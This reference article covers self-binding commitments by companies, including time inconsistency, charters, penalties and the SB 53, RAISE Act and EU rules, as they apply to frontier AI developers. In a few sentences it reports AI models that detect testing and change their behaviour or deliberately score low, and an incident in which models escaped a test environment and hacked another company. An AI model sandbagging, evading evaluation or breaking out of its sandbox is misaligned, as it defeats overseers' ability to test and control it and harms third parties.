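# Self-binding commitments by companies and their use in AI development

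## Why a company's promise about the future is hard to believe

A self-binding commitment is a promise about future conduct that a company makes difficult or damaging for itself to break, in a way outsiders can check. A company can write the promise into its founding documents, give independent trustees a say over its board, sign contracts that make a breach expensive, open its records to auditors, or install technology that blocks the forbidden act. The aim is a credible commitment, meaning a promise others have good reason to believe because keeping it will be in the company's interest or breaking it will be impossible. The theory comes from economics, political science and law. Much of the current interest concerns frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many of them publish a safety framework, a policy on which risks the company tests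 for and what it will do at given levels of danger.

A developer might tell a rival and a regulator that it will stop training any model that reaches an agreed danger level, such as the ability to guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. The rival would stop at the same level, but only if it expects the developer to stop too, because a firm that stops alone loses the market. The regulator would postpone stricter rules on the same condition. Both have reason to doubt the promise, even if the developer's managers are sincere, because the dangerous model may be two years away. By then it could be worth billions of dollars, investors may be impatient and other people may be in charge.

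In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called for slower development of frontier models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI agreed. The Los Angeles Times, in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), listed the obstacles as competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump. Most of Amodei's plan required other companies or governments to take part, but Anthropic took on one part alone. It promised to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

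The promises developers had already written down were weak on the most important point, whether they would stop. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve developers on, among other things, whether they clearly bind themselves to halt development when safeguards prove insufficient. The best four scored 50%, and the other eight scored 25% or less. xAI (now SpaceXAI), one of the best four, said only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" under certain conditions. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds that developers define what safety means, judge their own compliance and revise their commitments alone, while rivals can undercut any firm that spends more on safety. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* recalls a precedent from aviation, where Boeing, under pressure to catch up with Airbus,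 hid the limitations of its 737 Max and people died as a result.

### Time inconsistency

Economists call the developer's difficulty time inconsistency, where a plan that is best to announce today is no longer best to carry out when the time comes. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates it with a flood plain. Society does best if nobody builds there, so the government would like people to believe that it will never pay for dams and levees. But once houses stand on the plain, protecting them is the better policy. Builders know this in advance, so they build, and the army's engineers put up the dams.

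The formal argument needs only two periods. People make decisions x₁ today that depend on the policy π₂ they expect tomorrow, and S is the overall result. By the time someone sets π₂, x₁ is settled, so that person picks the best π₂ for that x₁ and ignores how expectations of π₂ affected x₁. This does no harm only if π₂ has no influence on x₁, or if x₁ makes no difference to S. Kydland and Prescott were clear that even a decision-maker who weighs the entire future may choose badly, because nothing makes that person count the value of the earlier expectation.

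For the AI developer, x₁ is the rival's decision to hold back, and π₂ is what the developer does when its model reaches the danger level. By then the rival has already held back, so the developer's keeping its promise can no longer influence that decision, and breaking it may earn the developer a great deal. A rival that expects this does not hold back, so both firms race even though both would have preferred to stop.

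A company might want someone else to bind it because its own promises are hard to believe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) analyzes a game between two firms, one that builds a general AI model and one that adapts it for a particular use. In some versions of the game, a legal minimum for safety leaves both firms better off and makes the technology safer, because it holds each firm to an agreement that neither could guarantee by itself.

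### The advantage of giving up options

Two decades before Kydland and Prescott, the economist Thomas Schelling described how a party can make its own word believable. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay no more than $16,000. Merely saying so would not convince the seller. But the buyer could make an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $16,001 would then cost him over $21,000, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer gets a better price by limiting his own options.

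Schelling also saw that the seller could undo the bet by offering the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. The strength of a commitment therefore depends on who can cancel it and what would persuade them to do so.

The house buyer uses the tactic to pressure the other side, whereas the AI developer wants to reassure. Schelling discussed reassuring promises separately. He noted that one of the legal privileges of corporations is the "right" to be sued. Few people would lend to a corporation or sign a contract with one without this right, even though it looks like a burden once a suit arrives. If a promise cannot be enforced, for instance because a contractor has no assets with which to pay damages, the parties may not reach a deal. The two uses are hard to separate in practice. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use" because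 it helps people both cooperate and extort.

### Constitutions as commitment devices

A king's promise to repay a loan is harder to believe than a corporation's, because nobody can easily sue a king. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, studied how the English Crown gained lenders' trust. In 1617 James I raised a forced loan of about £100,000 in London, for one year at 10 percent. He paid that year's interest but not the principal. His son Charles I later cut the rate to 8 percent, and the lenders waited until 1628 for their money.

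North and Weingast argued that a ruler can establish commitment in two ways: by a record of responsible behaviour, or by submitting to rules that leave no leeway for breaking promises. They had seldom observed the first, and argued that a king protects his reputation so that he can borrow again, but gives future loans little weight when a war threatens his survival. After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of its loans. Parliament gained the right to audit spending, the king could no longer dismiss judges at will, and the dethroning of two kings served as a warning. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, which North and Weingast took as evidence that lenders now believed the Crown's promises.

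Other scholars have disputed that reading. *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (2012) summarises their objections that the most important reforms came piecemeal before 1688, and that neither interest rates on government debt nor the enforcement of property rights improved sharply afterwards. The article itself points to a different set of constitutional reforms. The borrowing figures are therefore weaker evidence than they look about which constraint persuaded lenders. The reasoning about reputation under strain does not depend on those figures, and it also applies well to a company that fears falling behind its competitors.

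A company is subject to courts, so it can make believable promises more easily than a king can. An AI developer, however, faces two particular problems. Patell and Guest (2026) describe both in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which is about how the United States could assure other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, but the problems also apply to firms. The first is the power shift problem. A penalty has to outweigh what the company would gain by breaking its promise at the time it is tempted to, and a sum that is very large today might seem trivial after AI has brought about massive growth. The second is the type shift problem. Decision-makers leave, and those who stay change their aims, so even an honest account of a company's intentions today is poor evidence of its later ones.

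### Commitments and signals of good character

A signal is anything observable that gives information about a firm, while a commitment changes what the firm stands to lose, or is able to do, when the time comes. Public discussion often confuses the two. In TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, the analyst Carolina Milanesi read Amodei's call for a slowdown partly as a message to investors, who were about to value Anthropic as the company that takes safety seriously. Either commercial calculation or real alarm could have produced the essay, so a reader cannot infer the motive from the text. OpenAI's decision in the same days to postpone its own share listing probably cost more and to that extent was better evidence of present concern, but it left the company free to do as it liked the following year.

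Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, doubts that commitments deserve the attention they get. The argument depends on how easily a firm can fake a signal. A gazelle that leaps high in front of a predator proves its agility, because a slow animal cannot do it. But harmless frogs can and do mimic the bright colours of poisonous ones. A company's statement of ethical commitment is closer to the frog's colouring, because nobody can observe the intention behind it.

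Rosenstock also worries that outsiders may lack the power to extract commitments from AI companies, and that the companies' work is so complex that outsiders may be unable to tell whether a commitment has been kept. Rosenstock suggests that how to make commitments credible "may not be the right question", and that it could be more useful to ask whether the company is trustworthy in general. A trustworthy company is competent and treats the fact that others are counting on it as a compelling reason to act as they expect. Rosenstock also warns that relying on punishment alone starts an endless contest in which companies look for loopholes.

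The objection holds against bare statements. It is weaker against a promise with a mechanism behind it, because a company that forfeits a deposit loses the money whatever it intended. Assessments of trustworthiness also have the weakness that North and Weingast found in reputation, since they describe the firm under the pressures it has faced so far. The point about complexity is harder to answer, because if outsiders cannot tell whether a model has reached the danger level, the penalty for passing that level will never be imposed. The same act can also be both a signal and a commitment. A company that lets auditors in shows something about its character and makes it more likely that somebody will catch a later breach.

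### Checking before and checking after

Outsiders can verify a promise by checking beforehand that a breach is blocked (ex ante verification) or by checking afterwards whether a breach took place (ex post verification).

Suppose a haulage company promises a town that its lorries will never exceed 80 kilometres an hour. The town could verify this ex ante, by having a mechanic test each lorry's speed limiter before it leaves the depot, or ex post, by reading the recording device in each cab at the end of the month. A working limiter prevents speeding, but a recorder only reveals it, perhaps after an accident, so the recordings are useful only if the town can act on them, such as by collecting a fine. Both methods still require some trust, because a driver might tamper with the limiter after the inspection and the company might run lorries that it never declared.

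Checking afterwards whether a company kept its promise may be enough when money can repair the harm from a broken one. An AI developer's promise may concern harm that nobody can repair, which is a reason to prefer checking beforehand. But many of the things developers promise, such as judging their own test results honestly, cannot be enforced in advance the way a speed limiter keeps a vehicle from going too fast.

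### The working parts of a self-binding commitment

The first of a self-binding commitment's five parts is a testable promise. Schelling observed that the parties to a bargain often cannot see whether the other side has complied. They may have to base the terms on something they can observe, even if it is not what they care about, and set arbitrary limits where compliance is a matter of degree. An outsider can test the promise "We will stop training if the model scores above 60 on this examination", but not "We will develop AI responsibly". However, the score is only a proxy for the danger, and a company may learn to keep the score down without reducing the danger.

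A promise must also come with a rule on who may change it. The early Stuart kings rewrote the terms of their own loans, but their successors had to ask Parliament. If a company's board can delete a promise by an ordinary vote, it can do so as soon as the promise becomes inconvenient.

The third part is a way to detect a breach before or after it happens, such as Parliament's audits of royal spending. The fourth is a penalty large enough to deter a breach, or a block that makes one impossible.

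Finally, a court, a trustee or a contracting partner must have the legal standing to enforce the promise and a reason to do so. English judges could enforce the Crown's promises only after the king lost the power to dismiss them. People who draft corporate promises easily overlook this requirement, because a document can describe a severe penalty in detail without giving anyone the right to claim it.

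### When breaking the promise pays

A small calculation shows how the parts work together. It is this reference's own illustration, and the figures are invented. Let G be the company's gain from breaking the promise, p the chance that someone detects the breach, and L the loss the company suffers if caught, including fines, forfeited money and lost customers. Let q be the chance that the company lawfully removes the promise first, in which case it can go ahead without penalty. The loss falls on the company only if the promise is still in force, which has probability 1 − q, and only if someone detects the breach. A company that cares about nothing but expected money therefore keeps its promise when

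(1 − q) · p · L ≥ G

Suppose a company would gain $2 billion by breaking its promise and lose $3 billion if it were caught. Suppose also that it has no lawful way to remove the promise, so q = 0, and that the chance of detection, p, is 0.5. The expected loss is 0.5 × $3 billion = $1.5 billion, so the company comes out ahead on average by breaking the promise, even though the penalty is 50% larger than the gain. If p rises to 0.8, the expected loss becomes $2.4 billion, and the company does better by keeping the promise. The expected loss equals the gain when p = 2/3.

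Breaking the promise can become profitable again even if its terms stay the same. If the forbidden model turns out to be worth $2.5 billion instead of $2 billion, this happens at p = 0.8. This is a small-scale example of Patell and Guest's power shift. The loss L cannot simply grow to match, since a company cannot pay more than it has. The promise is also credible only if the rival and the regulator have some grounds for estimating the four terms themselves.

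Each device for binding a company acts on a different part of the calculation.

| Device | Term it changes | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Terms in the charter, the company's founding legal document | Lowers q | Changing the promise requires a set procedure |
| Independent trustees | Lower q; can also make the loss L more certain | People without a financial stake can resist a change or act on a breach |
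| Contracts and bonds | Raise L | The company owes damages or forfeits an asset |
| Third-party audits | Raise p | Independent examiners see non-public records |
| Disclosure duties that government imposes | Raise p | The public and officials learn of conduct the firm might have hidden |
| Technical blocks | None | The company loses the option to breach |

Technical blocks are different because they remove the company's choice. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* gives the standard example of a game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and one visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a comparable mechanism that would let users of AI chips irrevocably commit the chips to a set of rules for a fixed time and prove to others that they had done so. Such a block removes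 the choice only if it works and covers every route to the forbidden act. If the company can get around it at some cost, the earlier calculation applies again, with that cost subtracted from G.

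## How binding oneself differs from a legal duty to disclose

A transparency requirement is a legal duty to disclose information, which a government imposes whether or not the company wants it. The duty makes it easier to detect when a company breaks a promise, but it does not by itself create the promise. In a self-binding commitment, the company chooses to make a promise, and the commitment may need very little published information to work.

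| Question | Self-binding commitment | Transparency requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the content? | The company | The legislature or a regulator |
| Who can change it? | Whoever the commitment names, such as trustees or a contracting partner | The legislature or a regulator |
| What does it concern? | What the company will do in future | Mostly what the company has done, found or currently plans |
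| Who receives the information? | Whoever checks the promise, possibly a single examiner | The public, a government agency or both |
| What follows a breach? | The loss or block that the company set up in advance | A fine or court order for failing to disclose |
| Does it work across borders? | Yes, if people abroad can check it and someone can enforce it | Only within the government's jurisdiction, which may include foreign firms that sell there |
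| Can it exist before a law does? | Yes | No |

A rival deciding whether to hold back cares mainly about a developer's future conduct. Suppose a developer discloses everything about its current practice, including all its test results, and truthfully says that it intends to stop training any model that scores above 60 on an agreed test. A year later, a model scores 65. The developer publishes the score the same day, explains that it has changed its mind, and continues training. It has broken no disclosure rule, but the rival has learned of the change too late to act on it.

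Now suppose the developer publishes almost nothing. It deposits $3 billion with a bank and agrees to let an independent examiner test each new model in private. The examiner tells the rival only whether the model scored above 60. If it did and the developer continues training, the developer loses the money. The rival learns less than it did under full publication, but it has a better reason to hold back. It must still trust the examiner, and it needs some assurance that the developer submitted every model.

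A law can require companies to disclose information to the government without making it public. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, proposes a national register of the most advanced models. Developers would tell the government in confidence how large each model is, what data and tests they used and what they know about its capabilities, much as taxpayers report their income. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, so the government could quickly halt a model's deployment by suspending its registration. Hadfield starts with disclosure because governments and the public currently know little beyond what companies have chosen to tell them. The register would give the government power over a company, but the company would not be making any promise about its future conduct.

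Even complete disclosure may not tell outsiders what they need to know. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* contrasts a simple tool for predicting reoffending, whose workings are a trade secret that a court could order disclosed, with recent AI models that detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Access to such a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and training logs does not solve this problem. The same problem affects a self-binding commitment that depends on a test score, because a model that deliberately did badly on the test would not trigger the penalty.

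### California's SB 53

Some laws combine the two approaches by requiring developers to write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks, with government penalties for those that don't.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect at the start of 2026. Its heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*).

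Section 22757.12 of the California Business and Professions Code requires such a developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer sets danger thresholds, what it does when a model reaches them, how it uses outside assessors and how it handles risks from models that only its own staff use. The statute sets no threshold and does not require a promise to stop. With each new model, the developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It may redact trade secrets and security details if it describes and justifies the redactions. It must send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

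A developer that departs from its own framework or makes false statements about its compliance can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The law firm Davis Polk therefore describes the law as more than a disclosure regime.

The company may still amend its framework whenever it likes, without anyone's consent. If the change is material, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The company therefore largely controls q, the chance that it lawfully removes the promise first. In the earlier example, a loss of $3 billion and a detection chance of 0.8 were enough to deter a breach worth $2 billion. If q is 0.9, the expected loss falls to 0.1 × 0.8 × $3 billion = $240 million, which is too little to deter that breach.

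The statutory fine is also far too small for a case like this. Even if detection were certain and the company could not amend its framework, a $1 million fine would be one two-thousandth of the gain. Nearly all the deterrence would have to come from lost customers or other legal action.

A company could use the statute to bind itself more tightly. The framework must describe how the developer will revisit and update it, so a developer could write that it will weaken its stopping rule only after a year's public notice. As the statute is worded, dropping the rule without notice would then violate the framework. The fine would be no larger, but the company would be breaking the law, whereas an ordinary amendment is legal.

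OpenAI's framework, which it published in May 2026, soon caused a dispute. Nolan and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. The framework stated that OpenAI would give each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. OpenAI had since published no tiers for any of its major models. It had assessed recent models under a separate policy, its Preparedness Framework, which, according to the Midas Project, does not cover loss of control. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law.

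The law made violations easier to detect, because The Midas Project could make its case by comparing public documents. But fines for three violations could total at most $3 million. Tyler Johnston, the watchdog's founder, also said of companies, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." That freedom gives a cautious company a reason to promise less, since a vague framework is harder to violate than a precise one.

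### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 it does not yet bind developers. The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), closely follows California's SB 53. A large developer must publish a framework and comply with it. As in California, it may amend the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

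New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic, which may make vague drafting riskier. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law at the developers' expense and may consider additional reporting and publication requirements. That power could expand what a company must disclose, but it does not let the office stop a company from weakening its framework.

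Under New York's RAISE Act, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, including when a company fails to follow its own framework. Private individuals cannot sue under the act. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the earlier version capped penalties at $10 million and $30 million, and the amendment brought them closer to California's. For a company that stands to gain $2 billion from a breach, neither set of penalties would be a deterrent by itself.

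### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

Unlike the two state laws, the European Union's AI Act directly requires developers to control risk. Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models must assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm, whether or not they have promised to do so. According to Kodama and Chen, these duties apply above a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's, unless the EU's AI Office grants a waiver.

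Developers can show that they meet these duties by signing the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Signatories commit to creating, implementing and updating a "state-of-the-art" framework. They give the AI Office an unredacted copy, but only have to publish a summary, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risks. As with Hadfield's register, officials learn much more than the public does.

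A company that has signed the Code may amend its framework, but it must record what it changed and why, and send the new version to the AI Office. It has less freedom than a company in California to weaken the framework, because the new version must still be state of the art and the duties in the Act still apply. Meta declined to sign the Code. Kodama and Chen explain that companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply, for instance by comparing their own measures with the Code's, and may receive more requests for information and access.

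The Act does not make it a separate offence for a company to depart from its own framework. The European Commission can fine a company for breaching the Act's duties, and a company that ignores its framework loses its simplest proof that it met them. Fines are limited to 3% of global annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. When the Commission sets the amount, it must also take into account commitments the company made under a code of practice (*Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*).

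A fine that grows with a company's turnover is a much stronger deterrent than a fixed one. If detection is certain, a fine of 3% of turnover outweighs a $2 billion gain only when turnover exceeds about $67 billion. If the chance of detection is 0.8, that threshold rises to about $83 billion. A smaller company with a very valuable model could still profit from violating the duty, even after paying the fine.

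The Commission's powers to enforce these rules took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties themselves. The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. The Office first used these powers on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal requests for information. One set covered safety, security, independent evaluation and monitoring models after release, and the Commission has not named the companies that received it.

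### Federal moves against the state laws

The US government has spent a year trying to override, or preempt, state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists the main attempts as an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute. President Trump signed the order in December 2025. It set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, and it cut off some broadband funding to states with "onerous" AI laws. The administration has also opposed new state bills. A Utah bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

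Congress has been less willing. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A narrower proposal followed in July 2026, when the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House. The bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) provides for licensed outside organisations to assess whether the largest developers' frameworks are adequate, which goes beyond holding companies to what they wrote in them. But it would also bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

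Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November. Trahan has been reworking the bill so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The technology industry wants a single set of rules. Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, told a panel in December that inconsistent state rules burden smaller businesses most. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) also quotes Doug Fiefia, the sponsor of the Utah bill, who said "Three years is a lifetime in AI" in opposing another proposal to freeze state laws for that long.

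The outcome affects how important self-binding commitments are. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as introduced, states could add no new rules in those areas, and any stricter standard would have to come from Congress or from companies themselves.

### Broken promises as consumer deception

A company's public promise can have legal force in the United States even if no AI law mentions it. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that promises consumers one thing and does another.

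*Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023) applies the FTC's test for deception to the pledges that seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made at the White House in July 2023. The FTC considers the overall impression a statement would give a reasonable consumer, including what it implies, and compares that impression with what the company did. It has brought many such cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow a voluntary scheme for transferring Europeans' personal data to the United States. Some of the 2023 pledges were specific enough for similar treatment, such as the promises to test models internally and externally and to report their capabilities and limitations publicly.

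The law covers only what a company promised, though, and much of the wording of the 2023 commitments was vague or described future aims. Most of the FTC's privacy cases have ended in settlements, so courts have seldom ruled on how it interprets such promises. A first offence usually leads to an order to behave differently, with fines only if the company breaks the order. The FTC has a much weaker case if a company openly withdraws a promise before acting against it. Section 5 of the FTC Act also protects consumers, whereas those relying on a promise to stop training may be rival developers or foreign governments.

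Enforcement also depends on the FTC's priorities, which change with its leadership. In July 2026 the agency proposed a statement that federal law may implicitly override state AI laws such as Colorado's. A company that relies on the threat of FTC action to earn trust therefore depends on an agency whose aims may change as much as the company's.

States have nearly identical consumer-protection powers, and California has used its own. In November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) explains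 that the suit relies on public nuisance law and a state ban on "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified.

Bonta wants the court to order changes at OpenAI and to take away any profits from the practices in question. Taking away profits has an advantage over a capped fine because the loss rises with the gain, but it is not enough by itself. If a company gains $2 billion by breaking a promise, risks losing only that $2 billion, and has a 0.8 chance of being caught, its expected loss is $1.6 billion, which leaves an expected gain of $400 million.

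### Whether self-binding displaces regulation

Critics suspect that companies bind themselves in order to delay stricter laws. A public promise from the leading companies makes legislation look less urgent, and it requires little change from them if it mostly describes what they already do. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* concedes that the companies agreed only to what they wanted to, and that the 2023 pledges reflected some existing practices and appeared to leave out training data.

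Delaying regulation can do lasting harm. Suppose a regulator postpones stricter rules for two years because a developer has promised to stop at the danger level, and the developer then withdraws its promise. The regulator has lost two years and will need still more time to put a law in place. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but negotiations over its terms continued until March 2026, and the act comes into force about eighteen months after the legislature's first vote. A frontier developer may release several generations of models in that time.

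Critics can also point out that the laws that did pass, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, let companies set their own danger thresholds, which then become the legal standard. Legislators who have adopted such a standard may feel that they have dealt with the problem, even if no framework contains a firm promise to stop.

The best argument for letting private institutions set rules first is that legislators cannot yet write the rules they would need. In Hyperdimensional's *On Private Governance*, the policy analyst Dean Ball argues that nobody knows how to formally evaluate the safety or reliability of AI systems, so the first set of rules will probably be wrong. Governments are slow to correct such mistakes, partly for good reason, since a body that can imprison people should not change its rules from week to week. Private institutions can experiment more freely, and governments can later write what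 works into law. Ball admits that this means trusting the AI field with a great deal of power, and he also wants transparency rules and government oversight.

Ball compares early AI regulation to planning environmental permits on the first voyage to Mars, when the crew still has to work out how to get food and water. A commenter on the essay replied that permits would become urgent if somebody planned to pour toxic chemicals into the colony's water supply. The reply is fair, because uncertainty about the right rule is a good reason to let companies experiment with a customer-service chatbot, but a weaker one when a single failure could kill thousands of people.

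Still, the history of the state laws supports part of Ball's case. The New York legislature found that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them were giving consistent and sufficient information, so it made publication compulsory. The voluntary frameworks gave legislators definite practices to require and enforce. Companies can keep adding promises that no legislature could specify, such as the exact score at which they will stop. They can also make promises to rivals in countries where neither California nor the EU can enforce its rules.

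The critics' strongest charge, that voluntary commitments prevent regulation, does not fit what happened in California and New York. A weaker charge, that commitments delay or soften regulation, may still be right, because nobody can observe whether those states would have acted sooner or more strictly without them. OpenAI's behaviour fits either view. It opposed SB 53, but in August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The incident seems to have influenced the company more than its existing promises did.

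A company could promise to keep its commitment until a law at least as strict takes effect. The RAISE Act uses a similar test for incident reports, allowing federal rules to substitute for the state's only if they are substantially equivalent or stricter. To guard against withdrawal, a legislature could pass stricter rules immediately but suspend them for as long as the company keeps its commitment. The rules would take effect if the company withdrew, and if they forbade the same conduct, it would gain little by withdrawing.

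## Writing the promise into the company's charter

A developer that can rewrite its safety framework at will could move its promise into a document that is harder to change. An American corporation has two governing documents, the charter and the bylaws. The charter, or certificate of incorporation, is the founding document the company files with a state. The bylaws add internal rules, usually about matters such as meetings and officers' duties. *Stealth Governance* (2022) explains that both documents bind everyone who takes part in the corporation, including people who never read or agreed to them. A promise in either document therefore outlasts the managers who made it.

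Most large listed American companies are Delaware corporations, as are Anthropic and OpenAI. Under section 242 of the Delaware Code (*Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation*), changing a charter normally requires the board to propose the amendment and the holders of a majority of the outstanding stock to approve it. The majority is of all voting shares, not just the votes cast, so not voting has the same effect as voting no.

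Bylaws are easier to change than the charter. According to the Delaware Code's *Formation*, shareholders can amend them without the board, and the charter may give the board the same power. If it does, the directors can delete a promise from the bylaws at their next meeting.

| Where the promise is | Who can change it | Who can sue over a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework under California's SB 53 | The company, if it publishes the change and a justification | The state |
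| Bylaws | Shareholders, and often the board alone | Shareholders |
| Charter | The board and a majority of the stock together | Shareholders |
| Charter with a supermajority rule | The board and a larger share of the stock together | Shareholders |

Charters once restricted companies much more than they do now. *The History and Revival of the Corporate Purpose Clause* describes how early American legislatures granted charters one at a time, each for a narrow purpose such as running a bridge or a bank. Shareholders could have a court cancel anything the company did outside that purpose, and the state could revoke the charter of a company that abused its privileges. During the nineteenth century, states let companies write their own purposes, which became so broad that hardly any act fell outside them.

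### Aggarwal's proposal

In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Self-Binding Corporations*, law professor Dhruv Aggarwal proposes making charters specific again. Boeing's seven-page charter and Google's eleven-page charter both allow the company to "engage in any lawful act or activity". Boeing's has no policy that responds to the company's recent accidents, and Google's has none on data privacy, although the company's privacy practices have led to multibillion-dollar judgments. Google put the motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 investor prospectus, but it was not legally binding, as Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* points out.

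Aggarwal wants companies to write specific rules of conduct into their charters or bylaws, so that shareholders can sue the company or its executives for breaking them. For example, if Google's charter included rules for handling personal data, a shareholder could sue when the company broke them.

Shareholders can already sue directors under the Caremark doctrine, a line of Delaware cases that requires boards to make a good-faith effort to see that the company obeys the law. Aggarwal notes that this duty extends only as far as existing law, even where that law is inadequate. No American statute tells an AI developer to stop training at a given danger level, so a board that continues past that level doesn't breach this duty. A charter term would supply the missing rule. SB 53 may have narrowed the gap slightly, but a company can still amend its framework before passing that level.

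The proposal needs no new legislation. Delaware law lets a charter contain any lawful provision for managing the business or limiting the powers of the company and its directors, and Aggarwal adds that the state's courts have become increasingly willing to enforce novel terms as they would a contract. Charters have a firmer legal basis here than bylaws, because a charter can limit the board's authority to run the company, while lawyers dispute how far a bylaw can. Fisch (2017), in *Governance by Contract*, also questions the comparison with a contract, because shareholders' power over bylaws is itself limited.

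The harder problem is persuading managers to expose themselves to lawsuits. Aggarwal relies on institutional investors, such as pension and index funds, which own large stakes in most major companies and already press them on governance. These investors could vote for conduct rules, lobby managers to support them and encourage other shareholders to propose them. But shareholders can only ask a board to propose a charter amendment. They can adopt a bylaw without the board's help, but a later board may be able to change it by itself.

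Aggarwal gives two answers to the objection that more grounds for suing will bring more frivolous suits. First, each company chooses its own rules, so it can adopt only those worth more to it than the litigation they cause. Second, most major Delaware companies require shareholders to bring such cases in Delaware, where experienced judges would dismiss weak ones quickly. Quick dismissal matters because a Delaware charter cannot make a shareholder who loses pay the company's legal costs. The first answer raises a problem for AI safety, because a company that picks rules by their value to itself will tend to leave out the ones that protect outsiders to its own disadvantage, unless a rival or a regulator offers something in return.

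Experience so far suggests that few companies will volunteer to bind themselves this way. *Should Corporations Have a Purpose?* agrees that charter terms would be a legally effective constraint, but finds that few companies have tried to adopt binding ones. Even Salesforce, which advertises its commitment to society, has the standard "any lawful act" clause. Nestlé's articles say the company should "aim for long-term, sustainable value creation", and Novo Nordisk's say that it "strives" to act responsibly. Nestlé's shareholders approved the new wording in 2008 with 99% support, but it does not forbid anything, so the vote is little evidence of how they would treat a rule that could cost them billions.

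### A sample clause and a breach

An AI developer's charter might include an article like this one:

> (a) While the Corporation, or any company it controls, is training a frontier model, it shall submit the model to the Examiner, an independent laboratory, every 30 days and have the Examiner publish the score.
>
> (b) If a model scores above 60 on the Agreed Test, the Corporation shall stop all training of that model within 48 hours and not use it to train another.
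>
> (c) Any stockholder may sue to enforce this Article.
>
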